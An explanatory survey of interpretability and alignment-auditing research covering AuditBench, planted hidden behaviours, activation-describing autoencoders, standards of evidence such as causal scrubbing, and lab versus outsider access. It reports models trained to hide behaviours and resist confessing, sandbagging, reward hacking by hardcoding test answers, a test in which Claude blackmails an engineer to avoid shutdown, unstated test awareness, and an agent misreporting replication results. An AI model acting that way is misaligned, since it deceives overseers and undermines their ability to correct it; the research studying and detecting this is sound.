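Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Bricken's group turned to agents. The group's July 2025 paper, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. In a later game with human teams, Jordan Taylor and colleagues planted sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in some models, and black-box access was not enough for the teams to identify those models.

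AuditBench is the largest comparison so far. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess with either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

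| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Share of runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Openings of plain documents, which the model continued | 58.0% |
| Prompts that made the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Forced beginnings of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

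In the three most successful setups, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. When the agent had to write its own prompts, these tools made almost no difference. Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. They did help the agent find one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation. It found this bias in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features concerned AI governance and led the agent to ask about policy. But two of the black-box tools raised the number of successful runs to 15.

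Finding evidence was often easier than using it. Some models cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder returned features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding. A more capable agent might have followed up the clue, so the benchmark partly measures the investigator's skill. Agents also sometimes relied too heavily on summaries of earlier conversations. In half the runs where the agent read these summaries, it used its questions to test ideas taken from them, such as self-preservation, and asked far fewer questions than an agent with chat alone.

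Those conversations came from Petri, a tool that starts from written instructions about what to try. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that 111 such instructions, run on 14 leading models, brought out deception and attempts to undermine oversight. The results of this kind of audit depend on who writes the instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditors different material, such as transcripts from a related benchmark or only its abstract, and argues that this material can affect their findings.

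Anthropic has also tested its own audit procedure. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), one person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag either of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. With only three of them tested, the true detection rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence.

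### Discover with autoencoders, act with something else

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose to settle the dispute by arguing that sparse autoencoders are powerful tools for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less effective for acting on known ones. Probing, steering and unlearning start from a concept the researcher supplies, whereas discovery produces the concept.

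Their main example uses a large set of news headlines and data on how many readers each one attracted. Researchers train an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, pick out the features that best predict popularity, and have a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protest attract more readers. This procedure produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using standard methods for finding topics, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

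Peng and colleagues give a good reason why an unreliable feature does less harm when searching for hypotheses. If the protest feature missed half of the headlines about protest, a detector built on it would miss them too. But a researcher looking for hypotheses can take the feature's label, mark every headline that mentions protest, and check the prediction without using the feature again.

The proposal fits the evidence on known concepts, but Peng and colleagues use "unknown" in a weak sense. They mean that the researcher cannot say beforehand which concept answers her question, though she may know the concept well. In the headline study, she already has the question and a popularity figure for every headline, and she uses those figures to choose which of thousands of features to read. An auditor looking for a danger that nobody has imagined has no such figures. The success with headlines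 is therefore better evidence for finding the cause of a problem someone has noticed, such as Claude's replies in Russian, than for finding problems nobody has noticed.

DeepMind's researchers reached a similar view of what autoencoders are good for. In the discussion that Marks joined, one of them compared autoencoders to clustering, which sorts data into groups that need not be the true ones. He was unsure whether autoencoders suggest better hypotheses than black-box methods, which are easier to set up and don't require access to a model's internals. AuditBench now provides some evidence that autoencoders don't suggest better hypotheses, at least for an automated investigator. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts could accept their distinction and still see little reason to invest more in autoencoders.

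### Models that put activations into words

Some newer methods use a language model trained to describe activations directly, without a feature dictionary or its labels. One such model, called an activation oracle, answers questions about an activation, such as whether the model being studied thinks it is being tested. Researchers train the oracle on cases where they know the answer, for example because the prompt stated it, and hope it generalises to cases where they don't.

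Natural language autoencoders need no such answers. A verbalizer $V$ reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the recovered one. Both parts begin as copies of the model under study. Simple copies wrote nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained them on summaries of text written by another model. At that stage the descriptions explained about 30 to 40% of the variance in activations, and after reinforcement learning they explained 60 to 80%.

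This objective doesn't reward true descriptions, and the two parts could in principle develop a private code. The researchers tested for such a code by paraphrasing descriptions or translating them into French, which reduced reconstruction quality only slightly. They also edited descriptions and used the difference between the reconstructions from the original and edited versions as a steering vector. In one test, Claude had to finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". When they changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, Claude stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house", although the steering worked only about half the time.

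#### How much they get right

Descriptions of a model's activations reveal some things that the model does not report. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen to guess the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the gain may shrink as models improve.

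Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for unstated test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. They found signs of it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10, Claude never mentioned a test. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. The researchers treat the rates as useful for comparing evaluations, not as estimates of how often Claude believes it is in a test.

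The descriptions also help in auditing. Using only the descriptions and ordinary conversation, without any training data, agents could identify the planted reward-model goal. An autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The descriptions mainly helped the agents link odd behaviours to their cause, and agents did not find significantly more of the behaviours with them.

#### Invented content

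It is hard to measure how much the verbalizer invents. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* points out that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Researchers can check the verbalizer's claims about the text the model was reading, and many are false. For example, given a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. These checks do not show how often the verbalizer is wrong about what the model is thinking.

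Activation oracles have the same problem, but it is harder to spot. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked theirs why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did, it confidently gave an irrelevant story about a memorable brand name. Rewording a question shifted its scores by about 10%. The oracle can also guess from the question itself, so the researchers treat a description that mentions Russian unprompted as stronger evidence than a "yes" to a question about Russian.

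*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that reconstruction is a weak guard against invented claims. A scoring model scored the true description of an activation higher than descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternatives were fluent versions of the true description with one, two or four claims falsified, it scored the true one higher only 56 to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A description can identify an activation through its general subject and still be wrong on the claim an auditor needs. The title of another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), expresses the same objection.

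Researchers disagree about whether more training increases false claims in descriptions of activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that training with the standard method made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added unsupported details. Chen's alternative rewards a description for capturing the whole range of activations that would fit it, which slowed the growth of unsupported details and kept the gains in predicting behaviour.

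Bazzani and Mossing instead added a reward for claims that a language model could verify, and the descriptions became more accurate. The reward had to be added late in training because using it throughout made the descriptions vague. They also found that some kinds of information, such as a book's period, became harder to recover from the descriptions after the first 100 training steps, even as reconstruction improved. Better reconstruction therefore does not reliably indicate that a tool has become more useful for audits.

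### What a search misses

Planted flaws provide the most direct estimate of what a search misses, because researchers know which flaws exist. The estimate depends on how they planted the flaws. On AuditBench, average success across the tools was 51.3% on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. Even the hardest type may be too easy a test, because narrow training of this kind can leave readable traces that a flaw with more diffuse origins might not leave.

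Another way is to run two searches and compare them, as ecologists do when they estimate a fish population by catching, marking and catching again. If one search finds $n_1$ problems, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ appear in both, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose one search finds $n_1 = 20$ problems, another finds $n_2 = 15$, and $m = 10$ of these appear in both. The estimated total is 30, and the searches found 25 different problems between them, so about five remain. The estimate assumes that a problem found by one search is no more likely to be found by the other. Two tools trained on the same general text may well miss the same rare concepts, which would make the estimate too low. Combining different kinds of search helps more than combining similar ones. On AuditBench, an agent using chat alone found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs,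 compared with 37 using Petri's summaries. For excessive deference to users, the agent succeeded in 41 runs with the summaries and 17 with chat alone.

A model's own words sometimes expose a miss. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it wrote that the scenario looked like a test more often than the descriptions of its activations showed any such suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had read only 50 randomly chosen tokens of each response, because a description costs about 500 tokens to write. If the signs of suspicion occupy 20 tokens in a response of 4,000, a sample of 50 misses all of them with probability

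$$\left(1 - \frac{20}{4000}\right)^{50} \approx 0.78$$

Sampling was not the whole explanation, since even the tokens next to Claude's written suspicion produced descriptions that did not mention it.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging neighbouring activations so that one description covers a longer passage. This helped with invented facts, which left signs throughout the passage, until the average extended beyond the passage. It hurt with a secret word that showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply. The right width therefore depends on the kind of sign, which a researcher searching for an unknown problem doesn't know in advance.

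The choice of layer raises the same difficulty. In the model with the planted goal, descriptions of a layer just before the middle mentioned reward models, and sometimes the Oxford study by name. Descriptions of a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but never the idea that connected them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could recognise this as a failure because they already knew the planted goal.

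## Rigorous tests or fast exploration

Researchers disagree about how much checking a finding needs before others should believe it, and about whether strict checks protect a young field from mistakes or stop it from finding anything. A description of Claude's activations that mentioned reward models, for instance, gave auditors a good lead, but they could not tell from the description alone whether it was right. Researchers have no common standard for such checks. According to *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research that intervenes on networks, most studies improvise their own evaluations, which makes it hard to compare methods or measure progress.

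### Five grades of evidence

Rigour here means how hard researchers have tried to prove an explanation wrong. The table lists five grades, from weakest to strongest.

| Grade | What researchers do | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible story from examples | Read the inputs on which a component is most active and describe what they share | The component may also respond to inputs that nobody read |
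| Successful intervention | Predict what changing the component will do, then change it | Many other changes might have the same effect |
| Necessary and sufficient circuit | Ablate everything outside the circuit and check that the behaviour survives, then ablate the circuit and check that it fails | The result depends on what replaces the ablated parts, and a different circuit might also pass |
| Causal scrubbing | Swap all the activations that should be interchangeable if the explanation is right | Two properties that always occur together look the same |
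| Formal bound | Prove from the weights that the model's error rate stays below some number | The proof may cover only a tiny model or a narrow set of inputs |

Anyone can prove a bound on a small enough model's performance by running it on every input, without understanding how it works. A model that reads four numbers between 0 and 63, for example, has $64^4$ possible inputs, or about 17 million. Researchers who know how the model works can skip most of the cases, so a short proof is evidence that they understand it. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) wrote proofs of this kind for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. Checking every input is impossible for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has about $10^{47}$ possible inputs of ten tokens. ARC's estimates for AlgZoo also start from the weights, but unlike a valid proof, an estimate can be wrong.

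### Causal scrubbing on a small example

*Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, starts from the observation that every explanation implies that some activations are interchangeable. Researchers can test an explanation by swapping those activations and checking whether the model still works.

Suppose that a network reads three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and answers whether $x$ or $y$ is greater than 3. Researchers think that component A checks $x$, component B checks $y$, and component D combines their results. They think that $z$ and a further component, C, do not matter. To test this on the input (5, 6, 7), for which the answer is yes, they work backwards from the output:

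1. D's activation should depend only on the answer, so they pick another input at random for which the answer is yes, such as (8, 0, 4), and use it as the guide for D.
2. In (8, 0, 4), $x$ is above 3. They therefore take A's value of $x$ from any input where $x$ is above 3, such as (5, 1, 2).
3. In (8, 0, 4), $y$ is not above 3, so they take B's value of $y$ from an input such as (1, 2, 9).
4. A should ignore $y$ and $z$, so they fill those in from a random input. A might end up reading (5, 9, 6), and B might read (7, 2, 8).
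5. They take C's activation from another random input.
6. They run D on these activations and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

They repeat this for many inputs. If the explanation is right, the network still answers yes here, because A has read an $x$ above 3. If A secretly uses $z$ as well, some swaps will mislead it and the network will make more mistakes. The share of performance that survives is

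$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is the loss when researchers shuffle the correct answers at random.

Redwood's researchers replace a component's activations with ones from other inputs because they only want to know whether the component carries information relevant to the task. Setting the component to zero, or to its average, instead tests whether the model can do without the component's usual activity. Activations from random inputs keep the component's usual range and variation but lose any link to the right answer.

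#### What scrubbing found

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The researchers claimed that three attention heads deliver the result, and they made two further claims about how those heads get their information. When they tested the main claim with just one of the others, the model kept 88% or 84% of its performance, depending on which one they included. When they tested all three together, it kept 72%. Each added claim meant more swaps, and the loss of performance showed that parts of the explanation were subtly wrong.

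They also tested the usual account of induction heads in a two-layer model, on text where repeating a pattern was likely to help. Only 35% of the performance remained. After they revised the account, for instance by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, the figure rose to 86%. Induction heads are among the best-known findings in the field, so the low first score gave reason to doubt explanations that had passed only looser tests.

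A wrong explanation can still score highly. If $x$ were above 3 in exactly the inputs where $z$ was even, scrubbing could not show whether A checks the size of $x$ or the parity of $z$. An explanation can also score too well because it leaves something out. If some heads work against the right answer and researchers treat them as unimportant, the swaps remove those heads' harmful effect and make the rest of the explanation look better than it is. Redwood proposed letting an opponent add detail to the explanation wherever that would change the score most.

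### The case for looking before measuring

*Reflections on Qualitative Research* (Olah and Jermyn, 2024), an essay by two Anthropic researchers, defends the qualitative work at the bottom of the table. Sciences usually begin with qualitative discoveries. For example, people saw cells through a microscope long before anyone counted white blood cells to study cancer. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability is at that stage, since researchers still argue about whether "features" are a sensible way to describe a model.

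Their main argument is that a single number can help decide between two hypotheses but gives little help in thinking of a new one. A physicist can design an experiment to decide between two theories of gravity because those theories cover almost all the plausible answers. But a physicist in the 1800s who tested theories of why the Sun shines would have missed nuclear reactions, because nobody had thought of them.

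Summary statistics can also hide what matters. The four datasets in Anscombe's quartet have almost identical averages, spreads and correlations. On a graph, one is a rough line, another is a smooth curve, and in the other two the correlation depends partly or wholly on a single outlier. Olah and Jermyn describe a similar mistake by their own team. Tanh regularisation, a change to how sparse autoencoders are trained, looked promising on summary statistics, and the team realised it was a false lead only after looking informally at the features. Olah and Jermyn say some papers define a metric and measure it carefully but never establish that it tracks the property of interest.

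"Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes judging whether a qualitative finding is real by looking for "the signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells in cork, for example, needed no significance test. A modern example is the weights between curve detectors in an image classifier. The essay argues that such patterns are convincing even if researchers picked them from hundreds of uninteresting observations.

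Olah and Jermyn add the condition that the structure must not come from somewhere else. Some saliency maps, for example, look highly structured mainly because the original photograph is. Olah and Jermyn also acknowledge that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

### Explanations that look right and are wrong

Researchers have since documented several ways to fool oneself, including with methods that intervene on the model.

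#### Circuit scores and the choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues found that the indirect-object circuit scores above 100% for faithfulness under some kinds of ablation and below 0% under others. A score below 0% would mean that the circuit favoured the wrong name. Scores also rose with the number of sentences used to compute the average replacement activation. They concluded that Wang's group might have found a different circuit, and inferred a different algorithm, if it had chosen another kind of ablation.

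*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied statistical tests to published circuits. The circuit a small model uses to complete Python documentation passed the test of whether every part was needed. But two of the circuits approximated the model about as well after 20% of their connections were removed, so their original descriptions had included parts that did little.

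#### Illusions from subspace interventions

Researchers often test whether a direction in an activation carries particular information by swapping only that direction between runs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that this test can mislead, because the swap may activate a pathway that the model does not normally use.

An activation with two numbers, $(a, b)$, is enough to show how. Suppose that $a$ is 1 when the right name is Mary and −1 when it is John, but nothing later in the model reads $a$. Suppose that $b$ is always 0 in ordinary use, although the model would favour Mary if it were positive. A researcher takes the John activation, $(-1, 0)$, and gives it the Mary activation's value along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

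$$(-1, 0) + \bigl[(1,0)\cdot v - (-1,0)\cdot v\bigr]\,v = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Now $b$ is 1 and the model switches to Mary. The model ignores $a$, and $b$ never varies unless someone intervenes, but the researcher would conclude from the switch that the model stores the name along the diagonal. This explanation is false even though its prediction came true, so a successful intervention is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if the researcher searched for the direction with the largest effect.

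#### Findings in random networks

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with randomized weights. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether its main directions of variation at each layer correlated with the reviews' sentiment. Several correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, as about ten of every 200 such tests on pure noise would. A probe trained on the random network's activations also predicted sentiment better than guessing.

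Correcting for the number of tests is enough to remove the correlations. Probes raise a harder problem, because a random network still turns different words into different activations, and a probe can learn which ones go with praise. Such a result may be far better than chance and no better than the same method would achieve on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running the whole analysis on random versions of the model as well. If $r$ of $B$ random versions give a result at least as strong as the real model's, the p-value is

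$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + B}$$

so 20 random versions are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them matches the real model. This is cheap for many methods, because researchers don't have to train anything. They can scramble one layer's weights, or rotate the activations at random, and repeat the analysis.

The paper collects similar reports about saliency maps, circuit discovery and causal abstraction, and the comparison of sparse autoencoders with partly random ones gives a similar result. The paper traces many of these failures to the fact that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. Méloux and colleagues (2025) searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible circuits for the same behaviour. Many remained after they kept only circuits that were both faithful and as small as possible. More data would not help a researcher choose between them.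 She would need a different kind of intervention, for which the circuits predict different results, or she would have to report all of them.

#### Checks that run the code

Some errors in a study are unrelated to the explanation it proposes. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker on Claude Code that reads a study's report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests the findings on new models or data. They applied it to 30 pieces of interpretability research. Ten were published projects by human researchers. AI agents produced the other 20, half by replicating known results and half by pursuing open questions.

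More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one coherence failure, such as a conclusion that did not match the results. These figures make the work look worse than it was, because the checker ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one. Its reproducibility checks also counted crashed or repeated code as failures, and people agreed with its judgements about repeated code only 30 to 40% of the time. On average, the human projects passed 78.9% of the individual checks, and the agents' work passed about 75%.

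One agent, asked to replicate the indirect-object circuit, reported strong support for the hypothesis, though its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. The agent may have been repeating the original paper's conclusion from memory. Another agent computed its main score on the first 20 examples without saying so. Among the human projects, one study of removing concepts from models lacked the code for two of its reported experiments, and another project included a notebook file that nobody could open.

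Three of the researchers also judged the projects by hand, one person to each project, and found 87 failures. The checker found 67 of those and 51 others. Its agreement with the human judges was above 80%, but fell to about 45% when it could not run the code. This suggests that reviewers who read only the paper miss many failures, although one judge per project is too few to measure exactly how many.

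### Scores of zero

Gao wants the field to work toward stronger tests. Every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest ones, which *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* treats as good news because it leaves the field plenty of room to improve. Gao also expects researchers to find flaws in the tests as they make progress and to replace those tests.

He does not list the tests or the scores. Redwood's results on small models were well above zero, so his claim must concern stricter versions of such tests or larger parts of a model. A test that every method fails completely also gives researchers little guidance, because they cannot tell which of two methods that score zero is closer to being right. Weaker tests can separate the two, but they are a good guide only if progress on them leads towards passing the stricter ones.

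Gao worries that authors have little reason to switch to a stricter test. Suppose that a circuit preserves 90% of a model's performance under mean ablation and 60% under causal scrubbing. A paper that reports the 60% is more informative, but it looks less successful than last year's paper that reported 90%. Buck Shlegeris, one of the creators of causal scrubbing, later gave a similar explanation for why few people had adopted it. He said it was moderately annoying to implement and that "it makes your explanations look bad".

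Gao thinks the field should reward rigour more. Shlegeris, by contrast, thinks the explanations score poorly because they are bad, and that nobody will produce very faithful ones for models beyond toy size. He wrote that the poor scores were part of the reason his group left interpretability, and that people who use model internals should test their methods on downstream tasks. Another commenter pointed out that scrubbing had confirmed several explanations of tiny models, including one of how a network does modular addition.

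Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. A few months after publication, one of Redwood's researchers wrote that his biggest regret was thinking he knew how to interpret the numbers. He would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct, but he could not say whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right with some details missing or too wrong to use. Reporting the weak and strict scores together would reduce Gao's incentive problem, since readers could compare a new circuit with earlier ones on equal terms, but it would not settle how to interpret a score of 50%.

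### When a weak test is enough

Suppose a group has 100 ideas, of which ten are right. A quick test takes a day and passes eight of the right ideas and 18 of the wrong ones. A strict test takes 20 days and is always correct. Testing every idea strictly takes 2,000 days and finds all ten. Running the quick test first, then the strict test on only the 26 ideas that pass, takes 620 days and finds eight. For most purposes the group should start with the quick test. DeepMind's two-week limit on exploration rests on similar reasoning. But if the group publishes after the quick test alone, 18 of its 26 findings are wrong.

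A weak test is therefore enough when a better one will follow. The descriptions that mentioned Russian before Claude wrote any Russian were unreliable evidence about Claude's thoughts, but this did little harm because the researchers later found the mismatched training examples, which they could read directly.

A developer who builds a monitor needs to know its error rates on realistic requests. A correct account of the mechanism matters less, at least until attackers adapt. Even so, *The Dead Salmons* warns pragmatic researchers that a practical benchmark can also produce false discoveries if it lacks a comparison with a random network or an estimate of uncertainty.

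Certifying a model as safe is the hardest case because no later test will catch a mistake before people use the model. An explanation that preserves 86% of performance on ordinary text would not be enough, because it could miss the dangerous behaviour.

The two sides disagree largely because they have different cases in mind. Olah and Jermyn write about how to come up with hypotheses, and they want quantitative measurements once researchers know what to measure. *The Dead Salmons* is about claims that researchers present as established, and it exempts exploratory work from its framework. The two sides also share a test, since asking whether a pattern could have come from somewhere other than the network is an informal version of running the method on random weights. Olah and Jermyn would trust a sufficiently striking pattern without running that comparison. The comparison is often easy to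 run, so there is little reason to skip it when the pattern could have come from the input text.

They could still disagree about whether anyone carries out the stricter test after a quick finding. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, which is a sensible way to share preliminary results. Other findings circulate without such a caveat, and checking them can take years. Few circuits have had as many people looking for flaws as the indirect-object circuit, yet four years passed before anyone showed that it rarely reproduces the model's mistakes.

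## What frontier laboratories and academic groups each do

Critics could test the indirect-object circuit because anyone can download GPT-2 Small. Nobody outside Anthropic can run the same kind of test on the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 often recognises evaluations without saying so. The questions researchers can answer therefore depend partly on where they work.

### What each can reach

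| | Frontier laboratory | University | Non-profit | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the strongest models | Its own, not its rivals' | Open models only | Open models only | Open models only |
| Training data and checkpoints (versions saved during training) | Its own | Whatever developers publish | Whatever developers publish | Whatever developers publish |
| Compute | Very large | A few graphics cards, or time on a shared cluster | Depends on donors | Depends on investors |
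| Engineering support | Specialist teams | Mostly students, with shared software | Varies; some non-profits write the shared software | Specialist staff |
| Freedom to publish | The company decides | Researchers decide | Researchers mostly decide | The company decides |
| Freedom to choose a topic | Varies by team | Wide, if a grant or supervisor supports it | Wide, within the group's mission | Narrower, because customers pay |

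The entries on weights and training data describe the usual case, though a developer can grant an outside group special access. The entries on staff, publishing and choice of topic are impressions, because nobody has surveyed these groups systematically. Nanda's team, for instance, says Google gives it a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact. Some start-ups also work at a scale few universities can match, as Goodfire did when it trained autoencoders on DeepSeek's R1.

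### The tools outsiders share

Groups without a frontier laboratory's resources rely on a few shared tools. The largest set is *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which Google DeepMind built for its open Gemma 3 models. It covers every layer of every model size, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes tools for the chat-tuned versions. To produce it, DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters.

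A made-up example shows why the storage is so large. Suppose that a team records activations at 60 places in a model, that each activation has 5,000 numbers of two bytes each, and that the text contains a billion tokens. The team has to store

$$10^9 \times 60 \times 5{,}000 \times 2 = 6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

or 600 terabytes, for one model. A doctoral student who downloads the finished autoencoders avoids this cost entirely. But the tools describe Gemma, not the more capable Gemini. DeepMind says that covering the 27-billion-parameter size matters because some behaviour appears only at scale. Its example is a model of that size that helped to find a possible cancer treatment, although DeepMind did not train the tools on that model.

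Anthropic released code for its attribution graphs in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), members of its fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the code works on popular open-weight models. People can explore the graphs on Decode's Neuronpedia website.

Users can repeat Anthropic's Dallas experiment on a small open model on Neuronpedia. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports that suppressing the "Texas" features made the model answer "Albany", the capital of New York. At the time, prompts for the newly added Qwen3 4B could have at most 64 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model normally writes.

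Neuronpedia also hosts tools from several other groups. Its developers released the site's code and four terabytes of data in March 2025. Methods from the laboratories now reach outsiders quickly. According to the release notes in Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added natural language autoencoders in May 2026, in collaboration with Anthropic, and the Jacobian lens in July, the month Anthropic published it.

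#### Running experiments on a borrowed model

Researchers also need hardware that can run large open models. The usual 16-bit format takes two bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory, which fits on two 80-gigabyte graphics cards. A model with 405 billion weights needs 810 gigabytes, or at least 11 such cards, before counting its activations. Researchers must then split the model across several machines and adapt their experiments to the split.

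The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University developed with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, does this work for them. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds it. An experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes ordinary code that names the activations to read or change. In one example, the code raises the activity of three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.
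2. NNsight, the project's free software, records these instructions as a graph without running them.
3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model in memory.
4. NDIF runs the model with the changes and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep.

When three of its neurons are more active, Llama reverses its meaning and writes, for example, "lie" where it would have written "truth". Many people can run different experiments on one copy of the model, so they don't each have to load it. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the available models. Access is free, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only people with a US affiliation or collaborator can use the shared computers. Others can run the software on their own hardware.

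### What the dependence costs

Tools released by frontier laboratories make outside research possible and influence what outsiders study. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the many follow-up studies to Anthropic's promising 2023 autoencoder results as an example of the company's work becoming the community's focus. A flaw in a shared tool can also affect many studies at once, which was a risk for the 2025 autoencoder tests that relied on the first Gemma Scope.

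The models that outsiders study also tend to lag well behind the frontier. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) looked at the largest open model in each of 184 interpretability papers. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%. Better open models were available by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering difficulties kept people from using them.

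That explanation is plausible, but some researchers choose toy networks or GPT-2 Small on purpose, and the figure doesn't separate them from those who have no alternative. The figure is also two years old, and the group that reported it was building a service to close the gap.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* describes a problem it calls the open-weights assumption. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations. Researchers often justify these methods by citing the dangers of powerful models, but the developers of those models usually keep the weights secret. Developers can apply the methods themselves, as Anthropic does in its audits, but outside auditors cannot do so without access to the weights. A regulator who wanted an independent opinion would have to rely on the company or get access from it.

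### What outsiders should work on

Nanda's team thinks its pragmatic approach suits outsiders at least as well as laboratory staff, because prompting, probing and steering need less compute and infrastructure than elaborate methods. The team acknowledges its advantages, including access to frontier models and their training data, and says it largely left them out of its advice.

The argument about cost is sound. Palisade, for example, studied shutdown resistance entirely from outside the models. The argument about access is weaker, because the team's main example, the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, needed the model's weights and versions from different stages of its training. An outsider could cheaply repeat the steering on an open model, but would learn about that model, not Claude. The team also advises people to be among the first to study new behaviour, which is hard for outsiders when the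 clearest cases are in closed models, as they were for test awareness.

Others think universities should do what companies neglect, such as basic theory and independent checks. Matthew Marge, who manages an AI programme at the US defence research agency DARPA, calls universities "engines of deep, foundational research". Bau's defence of curiosity supports the same division of labour.

Companies have also done basic research in this field. Anthropic produced the toy models of superposition and OpenAI the weight-sparse transformers, and DeepMind published its own negative results on autoencoders. Independence is the better reason for outside checks, because a company that audits its own model before selling it has an interest in the result, however honest its researchers are.

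How much an outsider can check depends on what the developer releases:

- **Only the method.** Outsiders can try it on another model. In 2026 Nanda reproduced some of the Jacobian lens findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, which supports the method but cannot confirm what Anthropic reported about Claude.
- **The model itself.** Outsiders can test the original claims and extend them, as a 2026 study did when it examined single weights in OpenAI's sparse coding model.
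- **Neither.** Outsiders can only judge whether the written account is plausible.

Independent replication can come from rival companies as well as universities. Nanda, for example, works for one of Anthropic's rivals. Academic groups have done important checks, such as Stanford's AxBench comparison, but replication is a hard way to build an academic career because reviewers favour new methods.

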